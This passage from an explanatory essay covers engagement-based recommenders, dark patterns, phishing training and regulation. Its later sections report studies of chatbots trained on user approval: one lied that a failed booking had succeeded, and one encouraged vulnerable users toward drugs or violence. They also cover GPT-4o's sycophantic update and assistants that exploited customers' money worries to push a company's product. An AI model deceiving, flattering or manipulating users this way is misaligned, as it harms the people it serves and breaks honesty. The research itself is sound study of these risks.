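### Information that a recommender contains but may not use

Extracting a trait from an embedding does not show that the recommender relies on that trait. One way to check is to remove it. Feng and colleagues train a recommender so that the embeddings of different groups, such as men and women, become indistinguishable, and report that this protects private traits while preserving recommendation quality. If so, good recommendations hardly depend on those traits, although the recommender may still use tastes that correlate with them.

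Another way to test whether a recommender uses this information is to change it and see if the recommendations change. *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models* (2025) reports that adjusting features inside a recommender changed its recommendations in ways that fitted the features' apparent meanings. *From Knots to Knobs* (2026) describes a way to represent a user's profile as separate concepts that can each be turned up or down. If turning up the concept for horror films produces more horror films, the recommender is using that information.

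A system that uses information about a person may still not be using it for their benefit, as in the example of the dieting videos and the user with an eating disorder.

A feed that conflicts with users' values may still contain information about those values. Ranking every user's values in exactly the wrong order would take as much information as ranking them correctly. The conflict that Epstein and colleagues found on X was far milder and doesn't require such information. If X promoted posts about conformity to everyone, it would conflict with the values of users who care little about conformity, without having to identify those users.

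Recommenders use some information about what people care about, to the extent that it helps predict their reactions, so it is too strong to say that these systems have no representation of values. But engagement ranking leaves out whether people would endorse those reactions on reflection.

### When impulse and reflection disagree

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models this gap mathematically. It compares a feed to a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest who empties the bowl may hope the host won't refill it, but a host who goes only by what guests eat will bring more.

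The user in the model has an impulsive side and a reflective side. Four numbers determine what happens:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective side while it is still interested.
- *W* is the value of whatever else the user could be doing.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that the reflective side still wants more.
- *p* is the "moreishness" of the content, the probability that an item makes the user go on to the next one on impulse.

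A session has two parts. The reflective side wants 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and each brings a net benefit of *v* − *W*. After that, the user gets nothing from the feed but can't leave until the impulse fails, which takes another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average. Each of these costs *W*. The totals are:

expected time = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

expected benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

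Time here means the number of items, not minutes. Suppose *v* is 3 and *W* is 1.

| Moreishness (*p*) | Chance of still wanting more (*q*) | Time | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.25 | 3.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 6 | 11.25 |

In the first three rows, the user wants two items and gets a benefit of 4 from them. Raising moreishness (*p*) from 0.2 to 0.8 increases the unwanted items from 0.25 to 4, which cancels the benefit. At any higher *p*, a visit would do the user more harm than good on average. The user foresees this and stops coming, so time drops from six items to zero. A company that kept raising *p* would see engagement climb steadily until the user suddenly quit.

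The last row has the same average time as the third, but here the user stays because the reflective side wants to. An A/B test that measured only session length would score these two feeds equally, and both above the first.

The company in this model wants to benefit its users but fails because it sees only their behavior. If the FTC is right, Amazon had the information that company lacks, but its incentives conflicted with its users' interests. Better information would solve the first problem but might not help with the second.

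Behavior can still provide clues to what people want on reflection. Kleinberg and colleagues propose adding suggested breaks to a feed. If many people leave as soon as a break is offered, the content is probably moreish. If autoplay increases the viewing of celebrity gossip far more than of science videos, gossip is probably more moreish. A company could also ask people how satisfied they were after short and long sessions. But the researchers point out that such conclusions depend on the designer's ideas about how breaks and autoplay work, which the data alone can't supply.

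The model shows what could happen, but it includes no measurements of moreishness on any real platform. It also assumes that the reflective side's preferences are the user's real ones, which someone who watches silly videos after a hard day might dispute.

### Inferring value from engagement

Twitter tried to estimate value directly. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) used three days of data on how users responded to notifications about tweets. They assumed that users who pressed "See less often" had not valued the notification, and used those responses to work out what other behavior indicated about value.

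Suppose people press the button on 10% of the notifications they click on but don't value, and never on those they do value. If they press it on 3.5% of all the notifications they click on, then 35% of those clicks must be on notifications they don't value, and 65% on ones they do. Nobody can observe the first rate directly, so the researchers estimated it using notifications that Twitter had sent at random, which they assumed had no value to anyone.

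The percentages in this example are invented, but the actual estimate for clicks was also 65%. It was 77% for watching a video, 93% for replying and 95% for staying on a tweet for more than 12 seconds. An earlier version of the model gave only 32% for clicks, which would have meant that a click was a sign the user *didn't* value the notification. The researchers realized that people often click on a notification to see what it is before pressing "See less often". After they added this to the model, the estimates became plausible.

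So the method needs people to supply assumptions about what behavior means, and its estimates are only as good as those assumptions. The 93% for replies looks doubtful, because the posts people reply to on X match their values poorly. Someone who argues with every infuriating tweet and never presses the button would appear to value them all. The researchers checked that their estimates were in a sensible order but did not compare them with what users said in surveys.

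### Ranking by what people say they value

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues asked people about their values instead of inferring them. In their system, a language model scores each post from 0 to 6 on how strongly it expresses each of 19 values. The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the software adds up the weighted scores. Suppose someone sets caring to 1, achievement to −0.5 and the other values to 0. A post about volunteers that scores 5 for caring and 2 for achievement gets 4 points. A post boasting about a promotion, which scores 0 for caring and 6 for achievement, gets −3.

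This is almost the same arithmetic as X's formula, but the numbers describe the post instead of the user's likely reaction, and the user chooses the weights. Adding values to a feed therefore doesn't require a new kind of ranking software, although it does require users willing to say what they want and a way to label posts.

In the first experiment, with 141 people, the researchers ranked each person's feed by one value that the person had rated highly in a questionnaire. Participants could tell this feed from X's own in 76% of trials. In the second experiment, people set the weights themselves. Among the 47 who could adjust all 19 weights, the average correlation between their weights and their questionnaire answers was only 0.39. So even a perfect record of someone's values would not fully predict the feed they would choose. The system reordered only posts that X's feed had already selected,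 so it could not show people anything that engagement ranking had left out.

People also forget to use such controls. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, built a browser extension for YouTube's short-video feed, Shorts, that asks for preferences while people are watching. If someone watches several video-game clips and then dislikes one, it may offer to avoid such clips in future. In a ten-day trial with 15 people, users of Compass revised their preferences 11.5 times on average, compared with 0.14 times for users of a version that left them to start revisions themselves. Videos people had said they wanted made up 49% of the feed with Compass and 20% with the other version.

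Compass gets YouTube's recommender to respond to these preferences by simulating engagement. If a user decides on reflection that they want more science videos, Compass imitates the behavior of someone who watches them. The recommender can then recommend more of them without representing the wish itself. But the extension also inserts and removes videos itself, so the trial does not show how much of the improvement came from YouTube's own recommendations.

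## Does this steering survive attention, warning and investigation?

Most people in the experiments described so far had no particular reason to be on guard. In other research, knowing about manipulative designs seems to give people little protection by itself. Trying to resist the designs helps, but they still work on many people. Investigators have won refunds and bans, though only years after the practices began.

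### Spotting a dark pattern

In *I am Definitely Manipulated, Even When I am Aware of it* (2021), Bongard-Blanchy, Rossi and colleagues showed 406 British adults ten screens based on real websites and apps. Nine of the screens contained dark patterns. Each screen disappeared after 10 to 40 seconds, and participants then described anything in the design that might have influenced them. They knew in advance that some screens might contain no such elements.

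Among participants, 59% identified the dark patterns on at least five of the nine screens, and a quarter on at least seven. The researchers then explained each design and asked participants how strongly they agreed that it was likely to influence them, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The table shows seven of the nine screens.

| Dark pattern on the screen | Fully identified it | Average rating of own likelihood of being influenced |
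|---|---|---|
| Messages about high demand and limited time | 84% | 0.39 |
| Shaming the user for declining | 71% | −0.85 |
| Hidden information, one option more prominent | 54% | −0.49 |
| Autoplay | 49% | 0.72 |
| Trick question with a preselected answer | 40% | −0.14 |
| Hidden information with a trick question | 16% | 0.36 |
| One click to accept several things, required for access | 14% | 0.36 |

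Some of the most effective designs are among those people noticed least. Hidden information and trick questions were among the most effective patterns in the experiments by Luguri and Strahilevitz, while pressure to act immediately had no effect. People may have become used to that kind of pressure. Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues cite earlier research in which travel websites had used scarcity messages so heavily that consumers ignored them even on other sites. Obstruction can work even when people notice it, because a customer who recognizes an unnecessary page still has to click through it.

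Participants who spotted more dark patterns thought themselves slightly less likely to be influenced. Each additional pattern spotted was associated with a total rating 0.58 points lower, on a scale from −18 to 18. General awareness that websites influence people made little difference to the rating. The study's title comes from a participant who felt manipulated by video-streaming and accommodation-booking sites despite knowing what the sites were doing.

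Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues conclude that being aware of dark patterns does not equip people to resist them. Their evidence is weaker than this conclusion, because they asked people to predict their own behavior and did not measure it. Those predictions could be wrong in either direction. Participants worried much more about other people being manipulated than about being manipulated themselves, which suggests that some were overconfident. Others may have called a design influential only because a researcher had just explained how it was supposed to work.

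Newer studies also rely mostly on ratings. *User Perceptions of Deceptive In-Vehicle Infotainment User Interfaces* (2026) compared dark patterns on car screens with ones in online shops. In one experiment, 49 people rated the car designs more favorably before a brief tutorial, which removed most of that advantage. The study also found that subtler dark patterns aroused less suspicion, and concluded that telling users about them is not enough.

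*Mind Games! Exploring the Impact of Dark Patterns in Mixed Reality Scenarios* (2025) used videos of a city walk as seen through smart glasses that add digital content to the view. Viewers clearly recognized all the dark patterns, but the researchers suspect that emotional manipulation with a pleasant tone may lower people's resistance even when they recognize it.

People can also get better at resisting manipulation without getting better at noticing it. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), a test of defenses against manipulative chatbots, helping people at the moment of manipulation made them comply less often but did not measurably increase how often they noticed it. Asking people what they noticed is therefore a poor substitute for recording what they do.

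### People who were trying to resist

Kugler, Strahilevitz and colleagues, in *Can Consumers Protect Themselves Against Privacy Dark Patterns?*, did record what people chose. They built Air Studios, an imitation streaming service with real film titles and artwork and a sign-up process modeled on Netflix's. They asked a sample resembling the American adult population to sign up and test it. In the process, participants made six choices about privacy, such as whether to allow cookies, personalized advertising and the sale of their personal information.

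The researchers told half the participants to choose the settings they normally would and the other half to make the most privacy-protective choice every time. Some participants saw plain screens and others saw dark patterns. University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns* says the researchers recruited more than 1,700 people, while an article from the university's computer science department says they observed over 1,500. The smaller figure may leave out people who did not finish.

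In the cookie-banner experiments, people who accepted cookies may have wanted them. The instruction in the Air Studios experiment avoids this problem, because anyone with the privacy goal who still gave up data had failed at what they were trying to do.

According to the summary in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Digital Digest*, obstruction, visual interference, preselection and confusing wording remained "strikingly effective" among people who had the privacy goal and understood it. The experiment also provided the first published evidence that nagging works on its own. In Air Studios, nagging meant asking people to reconsider after they had refused.

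The University of Chicago reports that the goal gave people some protection. But a dark pattern can remain effective even if the instruction helps a lot. Suppose, using invented figures, that the pattern raises the share of people who give up their data from 40% to 60% without the instruction and from 10% to 25% with it. The instruction would prevent more than half of the disclosures on the manipulative screen, but the pattern would still more than double disclosures among people trying to avoid them.

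When people could see an option to stop the sale of their data, a large majority used it, and a "substantial minority" overcame dark patterns to do so. The Law School reports that the dark patterns affected rich and poor, young and old, and people at all levels of education. Luguri and Strahilevitz had found that less educated people were more likely to give in to mild dark patterns, but education may protect people less than their experiment suggested.

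This is the best evidence that shallow steering can defeat people who are trying to resist it, but the participants were not scrutinizing the screens as deliberately as an auditor would. The researchers chose the participants' goal and did not warn them that somebody had designed the screens to thwart it. The participants were testing a film website for an experiment, so they had little to lose by getting a setting wrong, and no colleague would check their choices afterward.

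Higher stakes might make people more careful, but being careful takes time. EPIC's *Good Luck Opting Out Manipulative Design Patterns in Opt Out Processes* (2026) discusses people at risk of stalking, or of having strangers publish their home addresses. They have a strong reason to remove their data from the companies that trade in it, but must send each company a separate request. Someone in that position might understand all the tricks on the forms and still not have time to complete every request.

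Careful people also have to make the right choice every time. Someone with a 90% chance of choosing correctly on each of six independent screens has only about a 53% chance of getting all six right.

### Eight months of fake emails

Phishing emails imitate ordinary messages to get people to click a link or reveal a password. They are not dark patterns, but studies of phishing training, unlike the dark-pattern studies, observe thousands of people making decisions at work over many months after repeated warnings.

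In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analyzed simulated attacks on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health. Employees received one fake phishing email in each of eight months in 2023. They knew that such exercises took place, but not when. The organization randomly assigned them to a control group or to one of four kinds of training. Employees who clicked on the link saw an error page if they were in the control group, or a lesson on avoiding phishing if they were in a training group.

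Employees in the training groups clicked only 1.7 percentage points less often than those in the control group. The organization also required annual security training for all employees, and those who had just completed it were no less likely to click than those who had completed it many months earlier.

Few employees paid attention to the training, so this does not show that good training is useless. More than half of the lessons ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. People who finished an interactive lesson were about 19% less likely to click later than people who received one and did not finish it. They may have been more careful to begin with, but people who finished a plain page of advice did no better than those who did not finish it, so the interactive lessons may have taught something.

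The content of the phishing email mattered much more than the training. Only 1.8% of recipients fell for a message about an Outlook password, while 30.8% fell for one about vacation policy. Training made little difference with the vacation message, which 31.0% of the control group clicked on, compared with between 29.9% and 32.0% in the four training groups. It helped more with an email about a login problem that few people fell for even without training, reducing clicks from 3.4% to about 1.1%.

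Employees care about vacation, but they presumably also care about benefits, and an email about enrolling for benefits fooled only 7.6%. The vacation email's success is therefore weak evidence that an attacker needs to know people's values. An attacker who couldn't explain the difference could send all ten emails and keep the most effective one, much as Upworthy's editors did with headlines, provided nobody raised the alarm in the meantime.

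The emails fooled 9.7% of employees in the first month, and by the eighth month they had fooled 56% at least once. Hundreds of people avoided seven emails and fell for the eighth. On average, each email fooled about 12.7% of its recipients. If everyone had been equally likely to click each time, roughly two-thirds would have clicked at least once, not far above the actual 56%. The 56% therefore reflects occasional lapses by many people, not just a small careless group.

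Some people are easier to fool than others, however. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) studied 17 campaigns in which a university sent fake phishing emails to 19,341 employees between 2016 and 2020. Someone who had clicked on one fake email had a 20% chance of clicking on the next, compared with 9% for someone who had not. Most of this gap seems to come from lasting differences between employees, such as technical skill or job pressure. But Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking and seeing the lesson that followed also *raised* the chance of clicking again by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points, perhaps because people learned that nothing bad happened when they clicked. Lessons that appealed to emotion or explained how to report a suspicious email could largely remove this effect.

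Reporting can help a group expose an attack even when some members fall for it. In the university study, employees clicked on 12.5% of the emails and reported 5.6% to the security team. If 20 people with those rates receive the same message and act independently, there is a 93% chance that at least one clicks and a 69% chance that at least one reports it. With 100 people, both are nearly certain. Each additional target therefore helps a thief who needs only one password, but increases the risk for someone who has to remain undetected.

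These employees weren't scrutinizing their email either. They had heard about phishing many times, but they were reading email to do other work. Ho's team cites a study in which emails threatening consequences for future failures worked as well as training. This suggests much of the benefit of training comes from reminding people of the danger, and a reminder can't keep someone suspicious of every message for eight months.

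### When an institution investigates

A customer who wanted to leave Amazon Prime saw the cancellation pages once, probably in a hurry, while the FTC could compare versions of those pages and read what employees had written about them. *Getting Trapped in Amazon's "Iliad Flow"* (2023) explains that such evidence matters because research on dark patterns often relies on screenshots, which can miss designs that work through a whole sequence of screens. A page that lists a member's benefits looks harmless in a screenshot but becomes an obstacle when it is one of four pages a customer must get through to cancel.

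The FTC's investigators could also draw on the results of Amazon's own experiments with clearer wording. A company that tests its pages leaves evidence of how each version affected customers' behavior. If an unclear page wins and the company keeps it, someone can later ask what the managers knew. A customer who sees only the winning page can't find this out.

The $2.5 billion settlement included $1.5 billion in refunds and a ban on such practices in future, according to the University of Chicago. Marshini Chetty, a computer scientist at the university and one of Kugler's co-authors, worked on the case. Most customers who try to deal with such pages on their own get a very different result.

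But the settlement came seven years after the first trials of clearer wording, and five years after an employee warned about what unexplained charges meant for poor families. The investigation uncovered what people inside the company already knew, but it did not protect the customers who signed up in the meantime.

Courts and regulators have also begun to examine addictive design. In 2026 a California jury returned a verdict against Meta and YouTube, and in July the European Commission issued preliminary findings on Meta. Scientists dispute whether heavy social media use is a clinical addiction, and a legal finding cannot settle that. The experiment by Allcott and colleagues found habits and self-control problems, which are common and do not amount to a diagnosis. The legal cases are also weak evidence about ranking by predicted engagement, because other product features could have caused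 the harm.

### How companies adapted to California's rules

Californians can legally stop businesses from selling or sharing their personal information, and businesses must give them a straightforward way to opt out. But Tran, Mehrotra and colleagues (2024) point out in *Dark Patterns in the Opt-Out Process* that businesses design this process themselves, which lets them add hurdles.

California has also adopted regulations against dark patterns, which Strahilevitz helped write. He and other researchers have since studied whether the regulations made such designs less common. The Law School reports that the regulations are working, but that companies are exploiting gaps in them and developing new kinds of dark patterns that regulators did not anticipate. It gives no examples or figures, so it is hard to tell how companies arrived at the new designs.

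Blind testing could produce this result without anyone intending to evade the rules. Suppose a company has 100 versions of a page and the regulations forbid 20 of them, including the one that works best. The company drops those 20, tests the other 80 and keeps the winner. If the winner is manipulative, it must be so in a way the regulations don't forbid, because the company dropped the forbidden versions before testing. To an outsider, this would look like a deliberate workaround.

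Trial and error alone could hardly have adapted to the regulations, though. Clicks arrive within seconds, but Amazon's one lawsuit and one settlement took years to arrive, and companies can't learn from penalties that rare through testing. Somebody has to read the rules and decide which designs they forbid. Most likely, then, lawyers exclude the plainly illegal designs and testing finds the most profitable of the rest. Some companies may also have people look for loopholes.

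Timing would help distinguish these possibilities. New designs that appeared on the day the rules took effect and stayed just within the wording of the rules would suggest planning. If companies drifted toward different designs over many months, testing would be the better explanation. Internal documents could settle the question, as they did much to explain the Prime pages. Either way, companies needed to learn more about the rules and how regulators enforce them, but nothing new about what their customers value.

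Companies can also change their designs faster than regulators can ban them, so a list of forbidden designs will always be somewhat out of date. In an earlier interview with the University of Chicago Law School, Strahilevitz compared regulating dark patterns to a game of "Whac-A-Mole" because programmers can change and test a page so easily.

Another approach is to regulate the result. According to the law student Manikandan, California responded to cases like Amazon's with a law that requires businesses to make canceling as easy as signing up. Such a rule covers new kinds of obstacles as well as old ones, but somebody still has to go through the cancellation process, notice the obstacle and compare canceling with signing up.

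## What happens when more capable systems are trained on people's reactions?

X's feed scores each post by the immediate reactions it is likely to get from a user. Some companies now train recommenders to increase engagement over weeks or months. A recommender that plans ahead could increase engagement by changing what people like, although so far only simulations have shown this. AI companies also train chatbots partly on users' ratings of their replies, and chatbots trained on simulated approval have learned to manipulate people. They also adapt their replies to the reader, so it is much harder to argue that they have no information about what that person cares about.

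### Why planning ahead changes the incentive

Russell's argument about political feeds applies to any recommender rewarded for engagement over months. Such a recommender can gain by making users easier to please, while one rewarded only for the next click gains nothing from this. Carroll and colleagues give two reasons why some tastes are easier to satisfy. More content may suit them, and people with strong tastes may engage more than people with mild ones.

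Rewarding only immediate results does not always remove the incentive. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike tested this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020), using a simple game in which a program repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers the program's score by half a point in the current round and raises it by a full point in the next. A program that always cooperates averages 0 points a round, while one that always defects averages −0.5. But a program that learns only from the current round's points should defect, because defecting always scores half a point more in that round.

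Programs trained in the ordinary way defected. The researchers then trained many programs side by side and regularly replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best. Large enough groups of programs often learned to cooperate. Each program still learned only from its current score, but the selection favored those that had benefited from their own earlier cooperation.

Russell made a similar point about A/B testing, and *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) makes the same point about the retraining and tuning of real recommenders.

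Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender in which seeing an article always increased a user's interest in its topic, and users who liked the top article came back more often. Adding the selection process made the recommender's predictions improve faster and users' interests change faster and further, but only among recommenders that were already fairly accurate. The researchers stress that users' interests changed because the researchers had built the simulation that way. The experiment shows that selection can speed up such changes.

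### What planning did to simulated users

Carroll and colleagues compared short-sighted and long-term recommenders. They represented each simulated user's taste as a direction on a circle, and made users in some parts of the circle choose more predictably than users elsewhere on it. Users also drifted toward tastes that suited the content they expected to see. The table shows average total engagement under three recommenders. The last two columns show how engaging the same items would have been if users had kept their original tastes, or if their tastes had developed under random recommendations.

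| Recommender | Actual engagement | With original tastes | With tastes developed under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximizes long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for changing tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Planning ahead raised engagement by 31%, but users came to choose items that would have been worth nothing to them at the start. The short-sighted recommender changed users' tastes in the same direction, but less.

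The penalty largely prevented the change. It also reduced engagement by 30%, which Carroll and colleagues describe as slight. That left the penalized recommender with less engagement than even the short-sighted one. A company that earns money from engagement would have little reason to accept that loss voluntarily. The researchers designed the simulation so that changing tastes would increase engagement, and they note that this won't be true everywhere.

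A mathematical model by Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, addresses how much a recommender needs to know to do this. Like X's search for posts by strangers, it represents a user's tastes and an item as lists of numbers, **p** and **q**, and multiplies them to get the match, **p** · **q**. Here each list is scaled to length 1, so the match runs from −1 (strong dislike) to 1 (a perfect match). After the user sees the item, their tastes become

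**p** + η(**p** · **q**)**q**

rescaled to length 1, where η sets how quickly tastes change. People therefore move toward things they already like a little and away from things they dislike.

Suppose η is 0.1 and the user's match with an item is only 0.20. If the recommender keeps showing that item, the match rises to 0.47 after 10 viewings, 0.81 after 20 and 0.96 after 30. The only information the recommender needs for this is that the user's first reaction was slightly positive. Keeping the user's tastes roughly the same is much harder, because the recommender has to learn what those tastes are and choose a mixture of items whose effects cancel out.

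In this model, it takes more knowledge of people to avoid changing them than to change them. This result assumes that liking something always leads to liking it more. Real people get bored, and a recommender that showed the same video 30 times would probably lose its audience.

### Recommenders that already plan ahead

Companies have started to use recommenders that optimize for long-term engagement. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (Maystre, Russo and Zhao, 2023) describes one that Spotify uses to suggest podcasts to hundreds of millions of listeners. It combines the chance that a listener will try a show with a prediction of how much they will listen over the following 60 days. The show that the most people would try may not be the one that the most people would keep listening to. Show A might attract 30% of listeners but keep only a tenth of them, or 3% of the total,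 while show B attracts 20% and keeps 40% of them, or 8% of the total. In one A/B test, the method increased listening from recommendations by 81% over 60 days among the users it affected.

Other companies report gains too. *RecoMind* (2025) describes a test on 40 million users of a video platform in which planning over a single session increased the number of videos watched for at least ten seconds by 15.81%. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports that a system that plans for a user's continuing relationship with each creator raised weekly retention on the Chinese video app Kuaishou by 0.021%. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes how Pinterest looks for early behavior that predicts whether users will return, then rewards its recommenders for producing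 it.

None of these figures shows whether anyone's tastes changed. Someone who listens to a podcast for two months may have become easier to satisfy, or may have found a good podcast. Spotify's experience also suggests that recommenders would struggle to discover subtle ways of changing people. Maystre and colleagues compare measuring the long-term effect of one recommendation to measuring the effect of one unhealthy meal on lifetime health. Their system worked because they told it to look for habits of listening to particular shows. They estimate that this reduced the data it needed by a factor of up to 120,000. A system that had to discover on its own that changing a listener's politics increases listening would not have that help.

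A field experiment on a short-video platform shows more clearly how a live recommender can learn something nobody intended. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a campaign to reduce late-night viewing. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform promoted short videos in which celebrities urged viewers to go to sleep. During the campaign week, late-night use rose by 14.75% among users who got the promotion, and their overall use rose by 2.18%. They kept using the app more for weeks after the campaign ended.

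Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been showing some users too few celebrity videos, which left it with too few reactions to correct the error. The campaign supplied the missing reactions, and the recommender then showed those users more celebrity content. On this account, their tastes hadn't changed. But the recommender had no information about the campaign's purpose, so it treated a video urging people to go to bed like any other video they watched.

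### Chatbots trained on approval

A recommender can only choose among existing items, while a chatbot can write a new reply for each person. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave perhaps the first clear demonstration that training on users' approval can teach a chatbot to manipulate them. The experiment started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. It talked with users simulated by other language models, who gave each conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on those ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

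Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training. In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking software returned an error that they couldn't see. Admitting the error earned bad ratings, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, a therapy chatbot learned to encourage users who said they were tempted to take drugs, steal or become violent, because those users gave it a thumbs-up when it did.

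Few real users would reward such advice, so the researchers also ran the therapy experiment with a group in which only 2% of users did. The chatbot learned to encourage those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

An invented example shows why such a small group can matter. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable. Careful advice gets a thumbs-up from 80% of ordinary users and 20% of vulnerable ones, while encouragement gets one from 10% of ordinary users and 90% of vulnerable ones. Average approval is 78.8% if everyone gets careful advice, 11.6% if everyone gets encouragement, and 80.2% if vulnerable users get encouragement and the rest get careful advice. Training rewards even this gain of 1.4 percentage points, and the company would see only that users were slightly happier.

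To do this, the chatbot had to tell which kind of user it was talking to. Each conversation came with background suggesting that the user was gullible or overly dependent on the therapist, for the vulnerable group, or independent, for the others. The chatbot could therefore learn a simple rule about which descriptions go with approval for encouragement. Williams and colleagues found that the exact difference didn't matter, and targeting still emerged when the background did not describe users as gullible.

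Attempts to prevent the behavior had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples did little, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying and instead tried to talk users out of their trips. The original model and the one that targeted 2% of users showed no difference on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

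All the users in these experiments were simulated, and the researchers admit that some of the users' behavior was unrealistic. They also tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, but this was too unstable to make the manipulation noticeably worse. So the experiments show that training on short-term approval is enough to produce manipulation, but they leave open what long-term planning would add.

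### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A few months later, a milder version of the problem reached real users when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

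OpenAI trains its models on a combination of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The GPT-4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. A forum post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), quotes the company's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

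Automated tests of the new model looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the model based on the positive results. By Sunday, April 27, it was clear that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

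This resembles Upworthy's headline tests, with ratings in place of clicks. OpenAI's written guidelines discouraged flattery, but its A/B test did not measure whether the model followed them.

It is less certain that the ratings caused the problem, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no experiment that separated their effects. Its account also includes no estimate of how many users changed their minds or acted differently because of the flattery.

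### Dark patterns in conversation

Researchers have since begun to measure manipulative behavior in chatbots more systematically. *DarkBench* (2025), a set of test conversations, tests for behavior such as flattery, favoring particular brands, pretending to have human feelings, and slipping in changes the user did not ask for. According to *AI Watchdog*, *DarkBench* found dark patterns in about half of conversations across 14 models. A successor, *ImpactBench*, simulates longer conversations and is meant to estimate the effects on the user as well as assess what the chatbot writes.

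In an experiment with 10,101 participants, how often a chatbot tried to manipulate people did not reliably predict how well it succeeded (Akbulut and colleagues, 2026, cited in Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026, *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*).

Sabour and colleagues (2026) gave AI advisers based on GPT-4o a hidden objective and measured the effect on people's choices. Jiang and colleagues report that this multiplied the odds that people would choose the worse option by five to eight. If we assume that 20% of people would have chosen it anyway, that share would rise to between 56% and 67%. Participants still rated the advisers as helpful.

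Jiang's own team tested whether chatbots use what customers reveal about themselves. They had 15 models act as a company's assistant in 540 everyday situations. In one, an airline customer asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher, and mentions that money is extremely tight. Without further instructions, the model recommended the refund in all 20 trials. When the company secretly instructed it to promote the voucher, it wrote, "Considering how tight things are right now, I'd strongly suggest" the voucher.

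To measure this kind of targeting, the researchers compared customers who disclosed a difficulty with otherwise identical customers who said the opposite, such as that money was not an issue. They then subtracted the difference that existed before the model had a goal:

targeting = (*V*₁ − *V*₀) − (*C*₁ − *C*₀)

*V* is the share of replies to vulnerable customers that used the disclosed situation to push the company's option, and *C* is the same share for the comparison customers. The subscripts 1 and 0 mean with and without the goal. If the goal raised *V* from 3% to 20% and *C* from 1% to 8%, targeting would be 17 − 7 = 10 percentage points.

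Fourteen of the 15 models promoted the company's option when told to, and 12 used customers' distress or money worries to do it. Among the nine open-source models, targeting was 10.4 points for customers short of money and 6.7 for anxious ones. Models tailored their replies to the difficulty, usually offering anxious customers relief and telling customers short of money that the expense was a saving or an investment.

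The models did not exploit every weakness. Customers who said they had nobody to talk to were no more likely to be targeted than those with friends and family, and customers who knew little about the subject were slightly less likely to be. Two newer GPT models behaved differently. GPT-6.1-sol hardly ever promoted the company's option. GPT-5.4-mini sometimes did, but it used money worries less often against customers who had them, and it advised one customer not to pay for the seat selection it was supposed to sell.

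The conversations were single exchanges with invented customers, so the study shows what the models write but not whether anyone would follow it. The exploitation was also hard to notice. Software trained on examples could tell replies that exploited a customer's situation from ordinary sales talk with 79% accuracy, while general-purpose language models reached at most 62%. When the company told the assistant to hide its goal, two people judging whether a recommendation came from such a goal were right 56% and 66% of the time on a sample of 50, compared with about 50% for guessing.

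### Does a warning help?

*AI Watchdog* tested a tool that monitors a conversation and warns the user when it detects a dark pattern. The 150 participants planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer them at set points. One group had no help. Other groups received a briefing on dark patterns beforehand or a warning at the moment of manipulation, and half of those groups also had to write a response.

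Without help, people followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. A simple warning at the moment of manipulation reduced this to 53.7%, the only statistically significant effect of any version. When people also had to respond to the warning, they followed 63.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. In all the groups, 80% of participants never reported a manipulative message. Flattery was especially hard to spot. People reported it 4% of the time and followed the accompanying recommendation 77% of the time.

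Each group had only about 30 people, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. It is also unclear how much the manipulation itself affected people's choices, because no group received the same recommendations without it, and people often follow ordinary advice from chatbots. In a national trial that *AI Watchdog* cites, up to 79% of 6,474 participants did so after a 20-minute conversation. A warning might work partly by making people doubt all of the chatbot's suggestions, including good ones.

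### How much does personal information add?

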